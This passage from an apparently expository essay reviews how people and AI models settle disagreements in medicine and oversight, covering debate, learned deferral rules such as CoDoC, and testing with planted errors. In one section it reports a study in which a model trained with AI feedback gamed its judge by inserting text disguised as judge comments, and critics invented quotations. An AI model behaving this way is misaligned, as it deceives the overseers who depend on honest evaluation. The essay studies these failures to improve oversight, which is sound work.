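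Stronger judges in the same study did about 3 points better with debate, perhaps because they could learn something from the opposing arguments. Seeing the disagreement also helps a knowledgeable person by showing which point to check. If two models settle on a wrong diagnosis before presenting it to a doctor, she may never learn that one of them had first proposed the right one.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

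The warning by Recchia and colleagues about this strategy draws on a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended up wrong (4.5 against 5.6 on average), and those who sent no messages did best. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. The pattern did not appear in a second task, where the questions were about long stories that participants had no time to read and prior knowledge didn't help.

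Suppose a person thinks they know the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and is right on 38 of them. On the other 60, they follow a model that is right 75% of the time, which adds 45 correct answers. Their total of 83% beats the model's 75%, even though they caught no errors in the answers they accepted. With a 98% accurate model, the same strategy gives 38 + 58.8 = 96.8%, slightly worse than the model alone. As questions get harder, the person also knows a smaller share of the answers, until they defer to the model on every question.

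Recchia and colleagues then tried to help people evaluate the model's answers. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time. People who could question it scored 69%, and those who also saw a one-round debate, with arguments for both answers, scored 73%, still below the model. In the main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Those with the suggestions scored 73%, and those without them scored 74%.

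The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. An opposing model could counter this by supplying the contrary evidence that people fail to find. But when GPT-4 had got a question wrong, domain experts thought that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. A specialist would need less guidance because they already know what evidence would show that the model is wrong.

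### Debate in training

Everything so far concerns judging a finished answer, but debate could also change which answers a model learns to give. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model, rather than a person, judges the answers. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a smaller model as its judge. In the comparison version, the model was rewarded when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model learned to be both solver and critic. The critic argued that the solution was wrong and earned whatever reward the solver lost.

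Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text written to look like a comment from the judge or an opponent. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

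The critics learned to object almost every time, even when their instructions told them to confirm correct solutions, because only objections earned reward. Some objections pointed out real gaps, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, critics invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply then improved the result. Rebuttals had added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, perhaps because nobody had trained those critics to win.

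If a critic always objects, its objection isn't evidence of an error, so the judge has to assess each objection on its merits. That favours knowledgeable judges, who can tell a quibble from a real gap. It also makes length matter, and in early trials without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. An expert could probably follow the longer explanation, but a judge who mistakes length for substance needs the limit.

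## How would one build and test a procedure that resists persuasion?

A reconciliation procedure should improve people's discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong, so that they yield more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. Blanket instructions don't improve it. A hospital could end wrongful deference by telling its doctors to ignore the model, but they would then reject its good advice too. Telling them to obey the model would lead them to accept its bad advice along with the good.

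### Choosing the tasks

For some tasks, building such a procedure isn't worth the effort. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) sort tasks into four zones by the relative accuracy of the person and the AI and by how much their errors differ. Both criteria limit what any procedure can achieve. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show why in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. If only the person is right in a share *a* of cases and only the model is right in a share *b*, choosing perfectly between their answers beats the better party's accuracy by the smaller of *a* and *b*. Four invented yes-or-no tasks illustrate this.

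| Person and model | Errors | Only the person right (*a*) | Only the model right (*b*) | Most a procedure can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 98% accurate | Person also wrong whenever the model is | 0% | 18% | 0 points |
| 80% and 98% accurate | Independent | 1.6% | 19.6% | 1.6 points |
| Both 80% accurate | Nearly all shared | 2% | 2% | 2 points |
| Both 80% accurate | Independent | 16% | 16% | 16 points |

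An elaborate procedure is clearly worthwhile when the parties are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. When the model is much more accurate and the person shares all its errors, every override is a mistake. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 JAMA essay that describes it as quite possible that AI alone will soon give better care than doctors who use AI, and that doctors' supervision could make care worse. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol recommend giving radiologists and AI separate roles because radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

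Shi and colleagues measured how much accuracy could be gained by choosing well between people's answers and a model's. They used 3,957 questions related to AI oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7%, the people were right and Claude was wrong, so choosing the right answer whenever they differed would have raised accuracy to 78%. People could add much more on questions about deception by AI than on questions about bias.

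### Rules that learn whom to follow

One can train a rule on past cases to decide when to follow the person and when to follow the model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe one such rule, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. The work was published in Nature Medicine in 2023. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic AI without changing it.

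For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the decision clinicians reached without the AI, and whether the patient had the disease, as shown by a biopsy, for example. At each level of the score, it estimates how often the clinicians and the AI were right, separately for sick and healthy patients. The hospital chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and CoDoC then calculates whether the clinicians or the AI did better at each score. If clinicians were right on 85% of past scans with middling scores and the AI on 70%, new scans with such scores go to clinicians, who read them without seeing the AI's opinion. If the AI did better on past scans with very low scores, it alone decides new scans with such scores.

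Screening finds few cancers, so many cut-offs fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore also uses cases with neighbouring scores when it estimates accuracy at a given score. This method beat a simple search for the best cut-off when past cases were scarce, but made almost no difference when they were plentiful.

The researchers tested CoDoC on records of 25,856 women screened in Britain, where two radiologists read each mammogram. If CoDoC had sent only some of the cases to the radiologists, the programme would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48 while finding as many cancers. Radiologists would have done 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1.

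On chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI systems but did not improve the two most accurate ones. To check whether a better rule could have improved those two, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on the same cases they used to test it, and there was still almost no gain. Those two systems' confidence scores contained too little information about when a radiologist would do better.

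Neither party can persuade the other under such a rule. But CoDoC chooses who decides before the clinician has seen the case, so clinicians can't object in the cases it assigns to the AI. The tests also used clinicians' past decisions, and clinicians might read cases differently if they knew they were receiving only the ones that were difficult for the AI.

Later systems have had mixed success. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies the idea to scarring of the liver and reports that radiologists needed to assess 73.7% to 92% fewer scans. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used a confidence cut-off to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI checker was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident,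 it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain was smaller on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained only 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI. The confidence scores were too weak a guide to which answers were right. Between a right and a wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right one only about 73% of the time.

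Most of these rules also treat a person's reliability as fixed. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) note that reliability changes with fatigue and other influences, and propose a rule that considers the person's recent performance. Such a rule needs outcomes that arrive quickly, but in the British breast-screening data, establishing the truth took up to 39 months of follow-up.

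### Assembling a procedure

A learned rule can settle the routine cases. For disagreements that deserve a closer look, the evidence so far suggests the steps below. Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but not the whole sequence.

| Step | What it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The person and the model each record an answer before seeing the other's | Anchoring in either direction | Tested: it can preserve independent answers but has not reliably improved final decisions |
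| Both get the same number of words and minutes | Winning by volume | Tested for its effect on persuasion; better decisions are inferred |
| Someone separates the claims that can be checked from those that can't | Letting a good argument hide a false claim | Inferred; related ways of splitting tasks have given mixed results |
| Someone checks claims outside the conversation | Relying on a party's own account | Tested, with mixed results |
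| An adjudicator decides without knowing which side is the AI | Favouring or discounting a source because of its label | Inferred |
| The person's record on similar cases sets the weight of a dissent they can't explain | Rewarding eloquence or confidence | Inferred, partly from learned rules |
| If the dispute remains open, a default applies that depends on which error costs more | Giving the decision to whoever argues longest | Inferred from the arithmetic of costs |

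The best support for outside checks comes from Jain and colleagues, who showed people different parts of the AI checker's output for the sentences it was unsure about. When people saw only search results and quotations from websites, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% if the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall if it was wrong (64%, compared with 61.5% without help). When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they reached 84% to 86% if it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong. In the research experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people had seen GPT-4's answer before they looked anything up, which may be why their checks helped so little. Walsh passes on advice from the study of consultants to check facts outside the chat and have separate models criticise the output, but that study tested neither.

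Splitting a problem into parts can fail if the model chooses the parts. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide questions and gave people the parts where its confidence was low. This raised people's accuracy by 10 to 25 points on some factual and reading tasks but didn't help them detect deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. When Shi and colleagues used a similar method, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts in one dataset, so people mostly reviewed its answers. A person should therefore decide which claims need checking.

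*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a simpler procedure already used in the German screening programme discussed earlier. Radiologists read each image before the AI can raise an alert, and a conference of radiologists decides on any recall. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those not using it, and did not recall more women. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups. The AI also labelled many images as normal from the start, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of reading first.

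### One disagreement from start to finish

Suppose a nurse on a newborn ward thinks an infant is developing an infection and wants antibiotics started now. The model rates the risk as low and recommends waiting for a blood test. Both recorded their answers separately.

Each side gets 100 words and five minutes. The model could have listed 20 reassuring findings, but it has room for only its best two. It writes that the infant's temperature has been stable for 12 hours and that she has been feeding normally. The nurse writes that the infant drank little at the last feed and that something about her colour and posture is wrong.

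A colleague marks the claims about temperature and feeding as checkable, and the nurse's impression as uncheckable for now. The chart shows that the temperature is stable, and the person who gave the last feed confirms that the infant drank little. The model had misread the record, which listed how much milk staff had offered rather than how much she drank.

A doctor from another ward receives identical forms, labelled A and B, with the statements and the results of the checks. Hiding the source is meant to stop the doctor from favouring a colleague, as radiologists in the Swedish screening trial may have done. The doctor may still guess the source, because a remark about an infant's posture probably comes from someone at the bedside. Hiding the source also removes useful information about how reliable each side is.

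The nurse's record restores some of that information. According to her form, 10 infants had an infection in 40 earlier cases where this side had an unexplained worry and the other side saw little risk. A nurse without a record could start with the average for nurses of similar experience.

The doctor still can't tell who is right, and takes the record's 25% as the best estimate of the chance of infection. If the only question were who is more likely to be right, the model would win. But the two possible errors differ in cost. Treatment is the better choice when the chance of infection exceeds this threshold:

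threshold = cost of needless treatment ÷ (cost of needless treatment + cost of delayed treatment)

If the ward has agreed beforehand that delaying a needed treatment is nine times as bad as giving a needless one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so the nurse gets her antibiotics. With only 40 cases on record, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%, but that whole range is above the threshold. The blood test later adds a 41st case to the record.

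If needless treatment were as bad as delay, the threshold would be 50% and the infant would wait for the test. The ward has to decide how bad each outcome is before a dispute begins, or each side will argue for the weighting that favours its answer.

### Testing with planted errors

A hospital that adopts such a procedure also has to test whether it works. AHRQ warns that human review of AI output depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always. Real model errors may be too rare, or discovered too late, to use for the test. The hospital can instead plant errors among correct outputs, record people's first answers, and compare how often they switch to the model's answer when it is wrong and when it is right.

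A test needs to measure both wrongful and rightful deference. If a procedure lowers wrongful deference from 50% to 30% and rightful deference from 80% to 60%, the gap between them stays at 30 points, and people have become more sceptical without getting better at telling good advice from bad. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports one average score over sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rejecting bad advice rather than accepting good advice.

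The number of planted errors decides what a test can detect. Suppose a hospital wants to tell a 50% rate of wrongful deference under its old procedure from 30% under a new one. By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These standards correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number needed in each group:

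*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

These 90 planted errors must all be in cases that the person first answered correctly, because nobody can wrongly give up an answer that was already wrong. If people's first answers are right 80% of the time, the hospital has to plant about 113 errors per group.

It needs still more if the same people answer repeatedly, because one gullible doctor's answers resemble each other and add less information than answers from different doctors. The required number grows by this factor:

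1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of counted errors per person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's responses are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). With six errors per person and a *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 2, so each group needs 180 counted errors, or 30 people.

Published trials are often smaller. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 22 physicians each received three cases with flawed recommendations, for at most 66 planted errors in total. That was enough to detect the large drop in average scores, but a study of that size could easily miss the effect of a procedure that cuts wrongful deference from 50% to 30%.

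The planted errors must also resemble the ones the model makes. Obvious errors would make people seem more vigilant than they are, and errors designed to deceive could make them seem more gullible. A hospital could reuse mistakes the model made on past cases whose outcomes are now known, which also avoids putting current patients at risk.

### What such a procedure costs

The procedure's most visible drawback is the time it takes. In the earlier example with a 90% accurate model, the person is right in 8 of 26 disagreements. If settling a disagreement takes ten minutes, staff spend about half an hour for every correct human objection. With a 98% accurate model, they spend more than two hours. An essay in The Lancet, summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), argues that time pressure is one reason human review often turns into cursory approval. Staff who have to settle every disagreement this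 way will probably start to skip steps.

The German programme limited this extra time by raising few alerts. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert and 30 seconds on those the AI had left unclassified. If each of the 2,233 alerts shown added the extra 69 seconds, together they added about 43 hours to a programme that read more than 260,000 examinations with AI support.

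A procedure that resists persuasion can also make people reject right advice, a harm that is less visible. Suppose it lowers wrongful deference from 30% to 10% and rightful deference from 80% to 70%. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, rises from 50 points to 60. Yet with the 90% accurate model, the person keeps 1.6 more right answers per 100 questions but misses 1.8 more corrections, so accuracy falls by 0.2 points. With the 98% accurate model, it falls by 1.6 points. Higher discrimination guarantees better decisions only if neither rate gets worse. Otherwise, the hospital has to weigh the two rates by how often each kind of disagreement occurs and how much harm each error does.

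Assistance can also make people worse at correcting a model's errors. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet correctly answered 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people without help. On questions Sonnet got right, people with help did 7.3 percentage points better. Overall accuracy hardly differed (61.7% and 62.5%), so a hospital that tracked only that figure would miss the loss of useful corrections. Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to these conditions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

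Testing can also change the behaviour it measures. If a hospital replaces one in ten outputs of a 98% accurate model with errors, the outputs staff see are only about 88% accurate. For an 80% accurate person, the chance that the model is right in a disagreement falls from 92% to 65%. Staff who notice will sensibly trust the model less, including when its output has not been altered. Replacing only one output in 100 lowers the chance to 89%, but each group then needs 11,300 cases to collect 113 errors. Separate test sessions avoid this problem, though people who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are on an ordinary shift.

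Finally, records go out of date when the developer updates the model. The nurse's 10 infections in 40 disputes describe her disagreements with the old version. If the new version catches some of the infections that only she noticed before, her remaining objections will be right less often. The hospital can run its stored cases through the new version before anyone uses it and recalculate each person's record against its answers. This may not take many cases, since CoDoC improved on both the AI and the clinicians at a new American site after adjusting to only 40 local cases.

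Stored cases can't show how people will respond to the new version's arguments, so the hospital also has to repeat the tests that use planted errors. People's responses can also change while the model stays the same. After participants in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate than people working without it.
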